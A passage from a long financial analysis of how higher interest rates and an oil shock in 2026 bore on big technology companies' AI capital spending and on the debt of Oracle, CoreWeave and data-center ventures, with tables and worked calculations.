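A lower share price can reduce investment because a company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet was raising tens of billions of dollars by selling shares in 2026. If its share price had been 10% lower, it would have needed to issue 11% more shares. Shareholders may also press managers to spend less when the share price falls.

In the last full week of March, seven technology companies lost more than $850 billion of market value, according to *'Magnificent 7' stocks wipe more than $850 billion in value* (Ferré, 2026). The seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the carmaker Tesla, so the total includes three companies that aren't hyperscalers and leaves out Oracle. Investors feared that rising inflation would keep interest rates high. Particle.news' *Big Tech Loses $850 Billion in a Week as Growth Sell-Off Deepens* linked the losses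 to higher bond yields, which reduced the present value of distant technology profits.

But the ten-year Treasury yield rose only 5.1 basis points that week, to 4.438%, according to EXANTE's *Will US oil majors deploy more CapEx?* (2026). A simple formula for the value of a share whose payouts grow at a steady rate forever gives an idea of how much that could matter:

Value = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

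With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5%, the denominator is 3%. Adding 5.1 basis points to the discount rate raises it to 3.051%, and the value falls by 1.7%. Microsoft's shares fell 6.5% that week, Alphabet's nearly 9% and Meta's more than 11%. The week's rise in yields could explain only a small part of falls that large, even for shares that are very sensitive to interest rates.

Meta and Alphabet had a more obvious reason to fall, since a jury had found them negligent for failing to protect young users. Apple was the only one of the seven to gain, after reports that it might open its Siri assistant to rival AI services. Particle.news also mentioned Alphabet research on reducing AI's memory use, though that mainly hurt memory makers such as Micron.

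Interest rates can explain more of the fall over the whole month. By the same formula, the 48-basis-point rise in the ten-year yield since the war began would lower a share's value by about 14% if investors raised their discount rate by the full amount and didn't change their growth forecasts. This result depends heavily on the invented 8% and 5%.

By late March, Microsoft's shares were roughly 32% below their October peak, Meta's about 25% below their high and Alphabet's about 15%, according to *The Iran war turned Mag 7 stocks into dip-buying bait* (Roytburg, 2026). Some of those losses came before the war. Investors had already grown uneasy about how much the companies were spending on AI, and the bank UBS had called Microsoft's Copilot assistant a disappointment.

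Robert Edwards of Edwards Asset Management told Roytburg that the shares had become attractive because their earnings yields (a company's yearly profit divided by the value of its shares) now resembled Treasury yields. The comparison also helps explain why the shares had fallen. An investor could get a similar yield from the US government without depending on AI, although Treasury payments don't grow.

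Technology shares were volatile again in late June, when investors expected the Fed to raise rates. PGIM's *Tech Volatility Returns as Rate Outlook Shifts* (2026) noted that borrowing costs could rise for companies spending heavily on AI.

### The warning that companies would spend less

Melissa Otto of S&P Global Visible Alpha gave the clearest forecast of a cutback. In *CERAWeek 2026* (Otto, 2026), a note on an energy conference in Houston, she wrote on March 30 that companies might postpone some of that year's capital spending to 2027 and 2028. She thought this might already explain some of the weakness in Nvidia's shares. In an interview the same day, she warned that expensive oil could lead to cuts in the first half of the year and a "really meaningful correction" in stock markets, according to Reuters' *Big Tech's $635b AI spending faces energy shock test, S&P Global says* (2026).

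Otto had thought companies might cut their spending plans in the second quarter, but they raised them. On April 24, she wrote in *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) that analysts' forecasts for hyperscaler capex were still rising. On average, analysts expected $622 billion in 2026, up from $379 billion in 2025.

The test isn't entirely fair to Otto, because her forecast depended on oil staying expensive. A ceasefire began on April 8, and by mid-June US crude was only about $3 above its pre-war price. But the companies were already raising their spending plans in late April, when peace was far from certain. The March 30 note was closer on interest rates. It cited S&P Global Market Intelligence's forecast that the Fed would not raise rates in the first half of the year and would raise them twice in the second. The Fed raised its rate in September, and in early December investors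 expected another increase within days.

The costs Otto worried about are small compared with the cost of the computers. A 100-megawatt data center costs about $4 billion. At 5% interest, and with Alphabet's mix of servers and buildings, repaying that in equal installments would cost about $603 million a year. If the data center ran at full power all year, it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $53 million at a hypothetical price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

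Otto mentioned a 30% jump in energy prices. If the data center's electricity price rose by that much, its owner would pay another $16 million a year. An extra percentage point of interest would add $27 million. Together these come to $43 million, or about 7% of the yearly payment, which a company with plenty of customers could absorb. Otto also feared that expensive energy would hurt consumers and slow the world economy. That could have hurt hyperscalers more, because they get much of their income from advertising and shopping.

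Capital Economics, a research firm, predicted in its main forecast in late March that the war would not derail the AI build-out, although a long conflict could push the S&P 500 stock index down to 6,000, as Roytburg reported. The companies' spending plans were consistent with that forecast at least until October.

### Spending plans after March

Fitzgerald collected the 2026 plans that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave with their quarterly results. The Microsoft figure in the first column is his own estimate.

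| Company | January–February | July | October | Plans for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | "Increase significantly" |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $175 billion | $170 billion | |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | |

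Some of the increase came before July. Fortune reported in late April that the total could pass $700 billion. Amazon kept its plan at $200 billion until July, but Alphabet must have raised its plan at least once in the spring, because Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026) describes July's increase as the company's third of the year.

The total is hard to compare over time because estimates assume different amounts for Microsoft. The $630 billion estimate from early 2026 left about $110 billion for Microsoft if the other three companies spent the most they had forecast, or $125 billion if they spent the middle of their ranges. Fitzgerald assumed at least $140 billion. Without Microsoft, the midpoint of the other three companies' combined forecast rose 11% between the winter and October, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

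Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its spending plan in October. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). She also said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft sold no bonds in 2026, so higher borrowing costs probably didn't cause the $5 billion reduction.

The four companies together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Some may still fall short of their spending plans. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it needed to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its planned range, compared with $34.9 billion in the third.

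The companies' spending plans rose most between February and July, before yields reached their highest levels. The plans hardly changed in October, a few weeks after the ten-year yield had been above 5%. This is weak evidence that higher yields had begun to restrain spending, because only two months of the year were left and the companies had already ordered most of what they would receive that year.

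Plans for 2027 are a better test of whether higher rates slowed spending, because the companies had more time to change them. Amazon and Alphabet both said in late October that they would spend more, and Gerut put Alphabet's spending at $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, over a third more than in 2026.

Shareholders disliked some of these plans. Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July after it raised its forecast. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, noted that the stock fell even though second-quarter revenue had beaten analysts' expectations by 2.2%, as free cash flow turned negative and the capex forecast went up. On October 29 the shares fell almost 13%, which erased $500 billion of market value and was their worst trading day ever. Disappointing search revenue was part of the reason. The falls had not led Alphabet to spend less by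 the end of October.

### Why the companies kept spending

Sales of cloud computing, the rental of computing power over the internet, grew quickly throughout the year. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 37% in the second quarter and 39.3% in the third, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. Amazon says its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. A company whose sales are growing that fast will usually still borrow if its interest rate rises from 5% to 6%.

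The columnist Conor Sen wrote in the Taipei Times in May 2026 that confidence in AI spending had wavered during the first month of the war, as it had after the US announced tariffs in April 2025. He said businesses then adopted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, faster than the industry had expected, and the hyperscalers spent more to keep up. If Sen is right, Otto gave her warning at about the worst moment, when investors were anxious and had not yet seen how quickly demand was growing.

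Some of that demand depends on money from investors, including the hyperscalers themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to use very large amounts of Amazon's own AI chips over several years. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. If higher rates or falling share prices made it harder for AI developers to raise money, they might rent fewer computers, and the hyperscalers could lose business even if they could still borrow easily.

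Fear of falling behind is another reason to keep building. In February, before the war, S&P Global (2026) predicted that the five largest hyperscalers would spend more than $700 billion in 2026, citing rising demand and their need to stay competitive. In October, Jassy called the moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that this wasn't the world Amazon lived in. A company that thinks this way won't wait a year for lower interest rates, because it expects its rivals to have taken its customers by then.

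Strong demand and fear of rivals both raise spending, so spending totals can't show which one drove it. Unused computers would suggest that companies had overbuilt out of fear. Hood's remark about demand and supply suggests that Microsoft had few. Jassy told investors that customers were using Amazon's AI chips almost as fast as it installed them, D'Innocenzio reported. Demand therefore seems the better explanation for 2026, though both executives were defending their own companies' spending.

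Existing contracts made it harder for the companies to cut spending quickly. In July, Alphabet had more than $800 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations, according to Fortune (2026). A company with such contracts may have to pay for equipment and electricity even if borrowing becomes more expensive. But existing contracts can't explain why the companies raised their spending plans. By the end of September, Alphabet's purchase commitments alone had reached $924 billion, so it had kept signing new ones after yields rose.

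Higher component prices may account for part of the increase in dollar spending. In its second-quarter results, Amazon listed memory chip supplies, along with interest rates and energy prices, among the factors that could affect its business. In May, Sen cited an estimate that computer software and accessories, which make up little more than 1% of the Fed's core price index, had caused about 18% of the index's average monthly rise that year. The rise in memory and storage prices showed no sign of slowing.

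If servers and networking are 65% of a hyperscaler's spending and their prices rise by 17%, the company has to spend 11% more for the same equipment. That would be enough to explain the whole increase in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta's spending plans. None of them gave figures showing how much of the increase was due to prices. The fast growth in cloud sales suggests they were also adding a lot of computing power, but perhaps less than the dollar totals imply.

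Higher equipment prices also make interest rates look less important. A 10% rise in server prices adds about 8.5% to the yearly cost of Alphabet's mix of servers and buildings, nearly twice as much as an extra percentage point of interest adds. Managers who accepted the higher server prices were unlikely to drop a project because of the higher interest rate.

### Why higher rates may still have reduced spending

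Higher interest rates may have slowed AI spending even though companies raised their plans. Nobody knows what they would have planned if rates had stayed low. Suppose, using two invented figures, that they would have spent $760 billion in 2026 at February's interest rates, and that they buy 1% less equipment for each 1% increase in its yearly cost. An extra percentage point of interest would then reduce their spending by 4.5%, or about $34 billion. Their plans would still have risen from about $640 billion to $726 billion, so the reduction would be easy to miss.

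Spending and interest rates can also rise together because something else raises both. When the economy is strong, companies have more reason to invest, and the Fed has more reason to raise rates. Higher rates could then discourage some investment even while total investment grows.

Comparing the companies gets around part of this problem, because they all faced the same economy. Microsoft sold no bonds, so higher yields should have held it back less than the others. From the winter to October, Amazon raised its spending plan by 10%, and Alphabet and Meta raised the midpoints of their ranges by 11% and 12%. Microsoft's plan rose 21%, according to Fitzgerald's figures. This fits the idea that higher borrowing costs restrained the others, but the evidence is weak because there are only four companies and Microsoft's starting figure is an estimate.

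The economist Menzie Chinn argued in July that AI investment was becoming more sensitive to interest rates. In Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026), he noted that US business investment rose throughout 2022 and 2023 even though the Fed was raising rates. Many people credited the AI boom. Chinn's explanation was that technology companies had been funding their investments with their own cash, which was relatively cheap and depended less on market rates.

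A company with $100 billion of cash flow and $90 billion of projects it considers worthwhile doesn't need to borrow, so it can mostly ignore the bond market. If it finds $130 billion of worthwhile projects, it has to borrow $30 billion, and the projects it borrows for have to earn more than lenders charge. When bond yields rise, the company drops the least profitable ones. Economists call this preference for using a company's own cash before outside money the pecking order.

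By 2026 the hyperscalers were moving into the second position. Fitzgerald calculated that the combined 12-month free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September. In the third quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. Chinn added that some companies had to pay lenders a noticeable risk premium, and that lower share prices would make raising any kind of money more expensive.

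Spending cash also has a cost, which weakens Chinn's contrast. A company that spends $1 billion of its own gives up the interest it could have earned, and it gives up more when rates are higher. Careful managers should therefore have responded to interest rates before they needed to borrow. Investment in 2022 and 2023 suggests that they didn't respond much, or that enthusiasm for AI outweighed their response.

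Chinn also thought AI investment might fall short of expectations. That hadn't happened by October, since Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all raised their investment plans after he wrote. His argument about sensitivity could still be right, because a boom in demand can hide how companies respond to a given change in rates, as it may have done in 2022.

Higher rates may also have little effect on spending for a long time and then a large one. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (September 2026) divides past investment booms into four phases. Companies first invest because they expect good returns, and they tend to continue even after the central bank raises rates. The boom turns when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance, and a period of lower spending follows. S&P thinks the main risk in the AI boom is that companies move from cash to debt before returns have justified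 the spending.

A company that expects a data center to earn 15% a year will build it whether borrowing costs 5% or 6%, but if it expects 5.5%, it would lose money at the higher rate. How much a rise in rates reduces spending therefore depends on how many planned projects would earn only slightly more than their financing costs. If there are few, several rate increases can have little effect, but companies can then cut spending sharply once expected returns fall.

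Amazon's accounts allow a rough estimate of its returns. AWS earned $54.7 billion of operating income in the 12 months to June 2026, $11.9 billion more than in the 12 months before. Amazon's capex in that earlier period was about $103 billion. If all the extra income came from that spending, the return was about 12% a year, after depreciation but before interest and tax. That estimate is lowered by including spending on warehouses and other things unrelated to AWS, and raised by including income that probably came from older data centers.

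At a 12% return, Amazon would still earn about twice what it pays to borrow, so an extra percentage point of interest would give it little reason to stop investing. But that return is an average for money spent by mid-2025, when Amazon was investing less than half as much per year as it planned for 2026. The next data center could earn much less if chips cost more or if competitors' new capacity pushes down prices. Hyperscalers don't publish expected returns on individual projects, so outsiders can't tell how close the lowest ones are to the cost of borrowing.

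## Oracle, CoreWeave and other borrowers with less room

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave earned $207 million from its operations and incurred $846 million of interest, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Amazon's operating income in the second quarter was 21 times its interest expense. Both companies were borrowing to build data centers while Treasury yields rose, but the increase mattered far more to CoreWeave.

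CoreWeave's interest coverage, which is operating income divided by interest, was 0.24. A company can survive for a while with coverage below 1 because depreciation lowers its operating income without using cash that quarter. But CoreWeave will eventually need that cash to replace its chips.

If the interest rate on all these companies' debt rose by one percentage point, Amazon would pay about $320 million more a quarter on its long-term debt, or 1.2% of its operating income. CoreWeave would pay $117 million more a quarter on its $46.9 billion of debt, or 57% of its operating income.

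### Four borrowers compared

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby said Meta has a credit rating of AA−, well inside investment grade. Mallaby said Meta's bonds due in 2066 yielded "well over 7%", or 140 to 180 basis points more than 30-year Treasuries. With the 30-year Treasury yield at about 5.3%, that spread gives a yield of 6.7% to 7.1%, so "well over 7%" seems slightly high.

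The journalist Vidya Ranganathan calculated that Oracle owed $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its yearly EBITDA. The ratio was below 1 at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A ratio above 4 is usually a sign of strain, though analysts calculate it in different ways.

Some entries in the table are estimates. If Oracle paid an average of 5% on its debt, its EBITDA would cover the interest 4.6 times, and its operating income would cover less. CoreWeave's debt was 3.2 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EBITDA can't exceed revenue, so its debt must be more than 3.2 times EBITDA, and probably much more. The Oracle yield is a Treasury yield of about 5% plus the November price of insuring Oracle's debt.

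| Company | Credit rating | Debt / EBITDA | Interest coverage | Bond yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AA− | Under 1 | | About 7%, due 2066 |
| Amazon | | Under 1 | 21 | |
| Oracle | BBB− (S&P), Baa2 (Moody's) | 4.3 | Below 4.6 | About 8%, five years |
| CoreWeave | Below investment grade | More than 3.2 | 0.24 | Above 16%, due 2032 |

Lenders care about how much a company would earn if it stopped building, compared with what it already owes. Negative free cash flow doesn't separate the strong borrowers from the weak ones. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast it for the six largest hyperscalers, counting SpaceX as the sixth, in both 2026 and 2027.

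Higher rates also raise weaker companies' interest costs sooner. Few investors will lend to them for 40 years, so they use shorter bonds, which they have to replace earlier, and loans whose interest rate floats with the market. If the Fed raised its rate by the 78 basis points that investors expected in early December, a company with $10 billion of floating-rate loans would pay another $78 million a year in interest.

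For the riskiest borrowers, the credit spread can matter much more than the Treasury yield. In June 2026 Applied Digital, a data center landlord, sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, as Stan reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). (CoreWeave, named in the headline, was the tenant, not the borrower.) Ten-year Treasury yields rose by about a third of a percentage point over those months, but stronger investor demand for this kind of debt more than offset the war's effect.

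### Oracle's last investment-grade notch

Oracle spent nearly $24 billion more than its operations brought in during the financial year ending May 31 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). S&P thought the deficit could widen to $42 billion. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US corporate debt, making it the second-largest borrower outside finance, after Amazon.

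On July 9, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB−, the last step above junk. It also cut Oracle's short-term rating, which covers debt of less than a year, from A-2 to A-3. It gave both ratings a stable outlook, PPC Land reported. On November 2, Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating, one notch higher than S&P's, but kept a negative outlook, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

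Losing investment grade would hurt Oracle because many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. They would have to sell into the much smaller junk-bond market, and $117 billion is a lot for it to absorb. One more cut by S&P wouldn't necessarily force those sales. Bloomberg's investment-grade index uses the middle rating of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so Oracle would drop out only if a second agency also cut it to junk.

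S&P admitted that Oracle's finances did not meet its usual standard for investment grade. On a call on July 13, its analysts described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers". They kept Oracle above junk because they expected its AI contracts to produce cash from their third year onward. Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, attacked that decision in a Fortune article, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. Koharki (2026) wrote that S&P had raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending in 2027 from $60 billion to $95 billion. S&P would reconsider the rating if debt rose relative to EBITDA or if free cash flow wasn't positive in 2028. It expected negative free cash flow every year from 2025 to 2027, so the rating depends on free cash flow turning positive in 2028, the first year for which that is forecast.

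Koharki also found it implausible that S&P expected Oracle's debt to rise 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs only 271%. Interest per dollar of debt would then fall by 28%, which he argued was possible only if Oracle's interest rates fell substantially. But it could also fall because debt taken on late in a year adds only a few months of interest to that year's costs, and because some of the interest paid during construction may count toward the cost of the building instead. Neither explanation obviously covers the whole gap, so S&P's forecast still looks optimistic.

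Traders were more pessimistic than either agency. By September, insuring Oracle's debt with credit-default swaps cost more than 200 basis points a year. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) put the cost at about 300 basis points on November 12, up from less than 60 a year earlier. In late November, *Credit Markets Brand Oracle* (Scott, 2026) reported that the credit market was treating both Oracle and SpaceX as junk.

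A price of 300 basis points can be turned into a rough probability:

Yearly chance of default ≈ price of insurance / share of the debt lost in a default

If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the implied chance of default is 3% / 0.6, or 5% a year. Sellers of the insurance also want a profit for taking the risk, so they probably consider a default less likely than that. Even so, the price of the insurance had risen fivefold in a year, while the ten-year Treasury yield had risen by about one percentage point.

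### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle's ability to repay depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounted for roughly half of the $638 billion in business Oracle had under contract in July, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle could have data centers it couldn't fill, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services. By November, Dubitsky put OpenAI's share at 45% of $664 billion. That was still about $300 billion, and OpenAI was spending more cash than it earned.

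Dubitsky has argued since December 2025 that Oracle risks losing its investment-grade rating. He adds $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts to about $135 billion of debt, and puts Oracle's true debt at 9.3 times its earnings. Treating the commitments as debt makes sense if Oracle must pay them whatever its customers do. But the leased buildings can bring in rent or cloud revenue, so the higher ratio mainly reflects Oracle's position if it lost its customers.

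Lenders were already worried about one of Oracle's projects. A large data center in New Mexico faced a possible delay, according to AFP's October article in The Straits Times, and Dubitsky reported that an $18 billion loan for the project had traded at 90 cents on the dollar. During a delay, interest on a construction loan keeps building up before the data center earns anything. At a hypothetical 7% rate, interest on $18 billion is $105 million a month, so a six-month delay would add about $630 million. At 8%, it would add $720 million.

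Oracle has responded by raising money from shareholders as well as lenders, and S&P based its stable outlook partly on the prospect of further share sales. Oracle appears to have sold all the dollar bonds in Brill's 2026 count before the war began. If so, higher Treasury yields had not yet raised the coupons on Oracle's own bonds, but they would affect the $10 billion of new notes that Moody's rated in November.

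A weak rating also costs a company money outside the bond market. A few weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, Milwaukee NNS reported. Utilities have to build power plants and lines for a large data center years before the customer has paid for them, so they also want to know whether that customer will stay in business.

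### The jump in CoreWeave's yields

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On Wednesday, October 14, after two days of heavy selling, the bonds yielded more than 15%. The average yield for all junk bonds that day was 8.41%, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The ten-year Treasury yield had risen by about 0.8 percentage points since mid-June, which could explain only about 15% of the increase in CoreWeave's yield.

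Phillips and Peck (2026) wrote in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that the cause of the selling was "tough to pinpoint". Early that Wednesday, the government reported higher inflation for September than economists had expected, and the ten-year Treasury yield briefly rose above 5.30%. This may have worsened the selling, but it can't have started it, because CoreWeave's bonds had already fallen the day before. A yield of 5.30% also wasn't much of a surprise, since Treasuries had closed at 5.29% two weeks earlier.

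Investors had been losing confidence in AI companies more generally. Semiconductor shares fell for a sixth straight day, and several companies had postponed listing on the stock market, including the Australian data center operator Firmus. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the research firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative debt that would need refinancing at "punishingly high rates". CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% that day. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of technology company.

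Treasury yields had fallen back by the end of the day, erasing their earlier rise, apparently because nervous investors were buying government bonds. A scare about CoreWeave can therefore lower the base rate for companies like Alphabet while making CoreWeave's own borrowing far more expensive.

CoreWeave's yields didn't come back down in the following weeks. By November 6, its 2032 bonds yielded more than 16%, and insuring its debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). The bonds have a 9.625% coupon, so at a 16% yield an investor would pay about $770 for $1,000 of face value. CNBC, whose report Owen summarized, linked the rise to new political obstacles to data centers.

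The lower price doesn't change the interest CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. But it planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, against revenue of at most $13.3 billion, so it couldn't put off borrowing until markets calmed. Borrowing $10 billion at 16% instead of 9.675% would have added $632 million a year in interest, when its operating income was running at about $830 million a year.

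On November 10, CoreWeave said it would sell no more unsecured bonds at the parent company through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. It had other sources of money. In the third quarter it raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, and $2.6 billion from a loan. It also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Customers were due to pay about $9 billion in advance over the following three months. Prepayments work like interest-free loans, but CoreWeave must later supply the computing without receiving fresh cash for it.

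CoreWeave was also arranging a loan at 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds yielded. The lenders would get first claim on payments from certain customer contracts, and CoreWeave expected the loan to have an investment-grade rating. The loan would lower CoreWeave's interest bill but make its junk bonds riskier, because if the company failed, bondholders could collect from those contracts only after the new lenders had been repaid.

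CoreWeave has $132.5 billion in contracts for future work to borrow against, about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Its revenue rose 168% in a year, but its interest costs rose 173% and its net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million.

### Inside Meta's Louisiana venture

Technology companies can also rent a data center that someone else has borrowed to build. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl to build a data center campus in Louisiana. Meta said that Blue Owl's funds would own 80% and Meta 20%. Blue Owl raised $27.3 billion of investment-grade bonds against its share, according to Fintool.

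| Party | Role | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl's funds | Own 80% of the venture | Their investment, before bondholders lose anything |
| Bondholders | Lend against Blue Owl's share | Interest and principal, if rent and the guarantee fall short |
| Meta | Owns 20%, rents the campus and guarantees part of its value | Its stake, the rent and a capped payment if it leaves |

Meta's first lease runs for only four years, though Meta can extend it. To reassure lenders, Meta promised that if it left during the first 16 years and the campus had lost too much value, it would pay part of the difference to the venture, up to a limit. Bondholders therefore rely on Meta's credit, although Meta hasn't borrowed from them.

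The bonds don't appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet because Meta treats the venture as a company it doesn't control and records its 20% stake as an investment. When the lease begins, Meta also records a liability for the rent it is reasonably certain to pay. That liability can be much smaller than the venture's debt if Meta counts only the first four years of rent. *AI Credit*, by another rating agency, KBRA, describes the growth of such off-balance-sheet commitments as increasingly important for lenders to consider.

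The war didn't raise this venture's interest payments, because Blue Owl had sold the bonds at a fixed rate in 2025. A new venture would have to pay more. If it borrowed $10 billion and repaid it in equal yearly installments over 25 years, it would pay $820 million a year at 6.5% and $897 million at 7.5%.

Who pays the extra $77 million depends on when the parties agree on the rent. If they set it after borrowing the money, the landlord can pass the cost on to the tenant. If they had already fixed the rent at $950 million, the landlord would have to absorb the increase, and the one-point rise in interest would cut the amount it has left after debt payments by 59%, from $130 million to $53 million. The technology company's own interest expense would not change in either case, so accounts like Amazon's can understate what higher rates cost.

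The tenant's credit largely determines whether lenders will fund a data center. Fintool contrasts the Meta deal with potential lenders' reluctance to fund a data center that Blue Owl was developing for CoreWeave. But in June Applied Digital borrowed at 7% for a CoreWeave data center, while CoreWeave's own bonds that month yielded 9.675%. One likely reason for the lower rate is that a landlord's lenders have a claim on the building, which another company could rent if CoreWeave failed.

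### Private credit funds

Much of the money for such projects comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying traded bonds. Life insurers supply a lot of the funds' money. In 2025, The Economist's *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar tech boom* reported that CoreWeave had borrowed from these funds to buy Nvidia chips. It also estimated the market for securities backed by data center debt at about $50 billion, up from almost nothing in 2018.

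Investors were already pulling money out of private credit funds in March 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to the war. Most private loans have floating rates, so the funds earn more when rates rise, as long as their borrowers can pay, but some borrowers will fall behind on the higher interest. A fund with many withdrawals may have to stop making new loans or sell old ones at a discount, which leaves companies such as CoreWeave with fewer lenders just when issuing bonds is expensive.

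Lenders were still willing to finance AI projects in mid-October but wanted more compensation, James Martin of the Japanese bank SMBC told Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle estimated that private credit could supply about $1 trillion for AI infrastructure. It advised funds to limit how much they lend to the industry before the boom goes further, and compared the danger to earlier overlending to software companies. Carlyle runs private credit funds itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the risk.

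### How trouble could spread

A CoreWeave default could cost its lenders a lot of money without causing a crisis. If they lost 40% of the $46.9 billion CoreWeave owes, the loss would be about $19 billion, less than Amazon's operating income in one quarter. The greater danger is that a default would change the value of other companies' debts and assets.

This could happen through chips used as collateral. CoreWeave and other neoclouds have borrowed against their Nvidia processors. If CoreWeave's lenders seized many of its chips and sold them quickly, the price of used chips would fall. Other lenders' collateral would then be worth less, and they might refuse to renew loans to companies that had missed no payments. Chips lose value quickly anyway, so lenders have little time to wait for a better price.

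If CoreWeave failed, its landlords would lose rent. Applied Digital needs CoreWeave's payments to service its bonds. It could look for another tenant, but CoreWeave's failure would probably have put other computing capacity on the market.

Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its shares in CoreWeave. The blogger vesperosint, in *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*, counts $2.25 billion of Nvidia investment in CoreWeave and argues that it helped the company get an $8.5 billion loan in March and buy more Nvidia chips. The blogger credits each dollar from Nvidia with about $15 of spending, which overstates the effect because lenders also looked at CoreWeave's customer contracts. But the sales at stake are much larger than the investment. If about 70% of CoreWeave's planned capital spending goes on servers and processors, as is typical for an AI data center, suppliers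 would lose about $13 billion a year in sales if CoreWeave halved that spending.

A default by Oracle could do wider damage than one by CoreWeave because Oracle owes nearly three times as much. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that if Oracle couldn't pay a debt, it "could trigger contagion" across AI finance, though he didn't estimate how likely that was. In a Bank of America survey that Patterson cited, almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

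Official warnings have been more general. In late September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, said that "the risk of a sharper correction persists", and was particularly worried that doubts about AI's development or adoption could lower investors' earnings expectations. This is mainly a warning about asset prices, not evidence that lenders are likely to lose money on leases or chip-backed loans. A fall in share prices would still affect lenders, because Oracle and CoreWeave both rely on selling shares or convertible notes to avoid borrowing more.

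Lenders to data centers can reasonably reply to these worries that a long lease to a company like Meta gives them a steady income whatever happens to the landlord, and that Meta could pay its rent even if it earned nothing from AI. Ratings and yields support this argument. The bonds for Meta's campus are investment grade, and CoreWeave expects an investment-grade rating for its loan backed by customer contracts.

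But the protection lasts only as long as the lease, so a four-year lease with options to extend provides much less of it than a 20-year one. It also depends on the tenant's ability to pay. Oracle still had investment-grade ratings in November, when the loan for its New Mexico project traded 10% below face value.

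## Whether AI borrowing itself pushed up interest rates

Higher Treasury yields made borrowing more expensive for technology companies in 2026, but by August many analysts thought the companies' own borrowing had helped raise those yields. Axios' *What rising Treasury yields are telling us* (2026) attributed the rise to federal deficits, "bonkers corporate borrowing" and uncertainty about how the Fed would act under Warsh.

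Heavy borrowing had probably already widened the companies' own credit spreads. An effect on Treasury yields would matter more, because it would raise the cost of mortgages, car loans and other companies' bonds as well. It would also mean some of the rise in yields would have happened without the war.

### Three ways AI debt could raise Treasury yields

When an AI company sells a 30-year bond, it adds to the supply of long bonds, and an investor has to take on 30 years of interest-rate risk, which bond traders call duration. A 30-year bond loses almost twice as much value as a ten-year one when yields rise by half a point, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds carries about as much of this risk as $1.9 billion of ten-year bonds. Pension funds, insurers and other buyers of long bonds can take on only so much of it, and to hold more they want a higher term premium on Treasuries as well as on company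 bonds.

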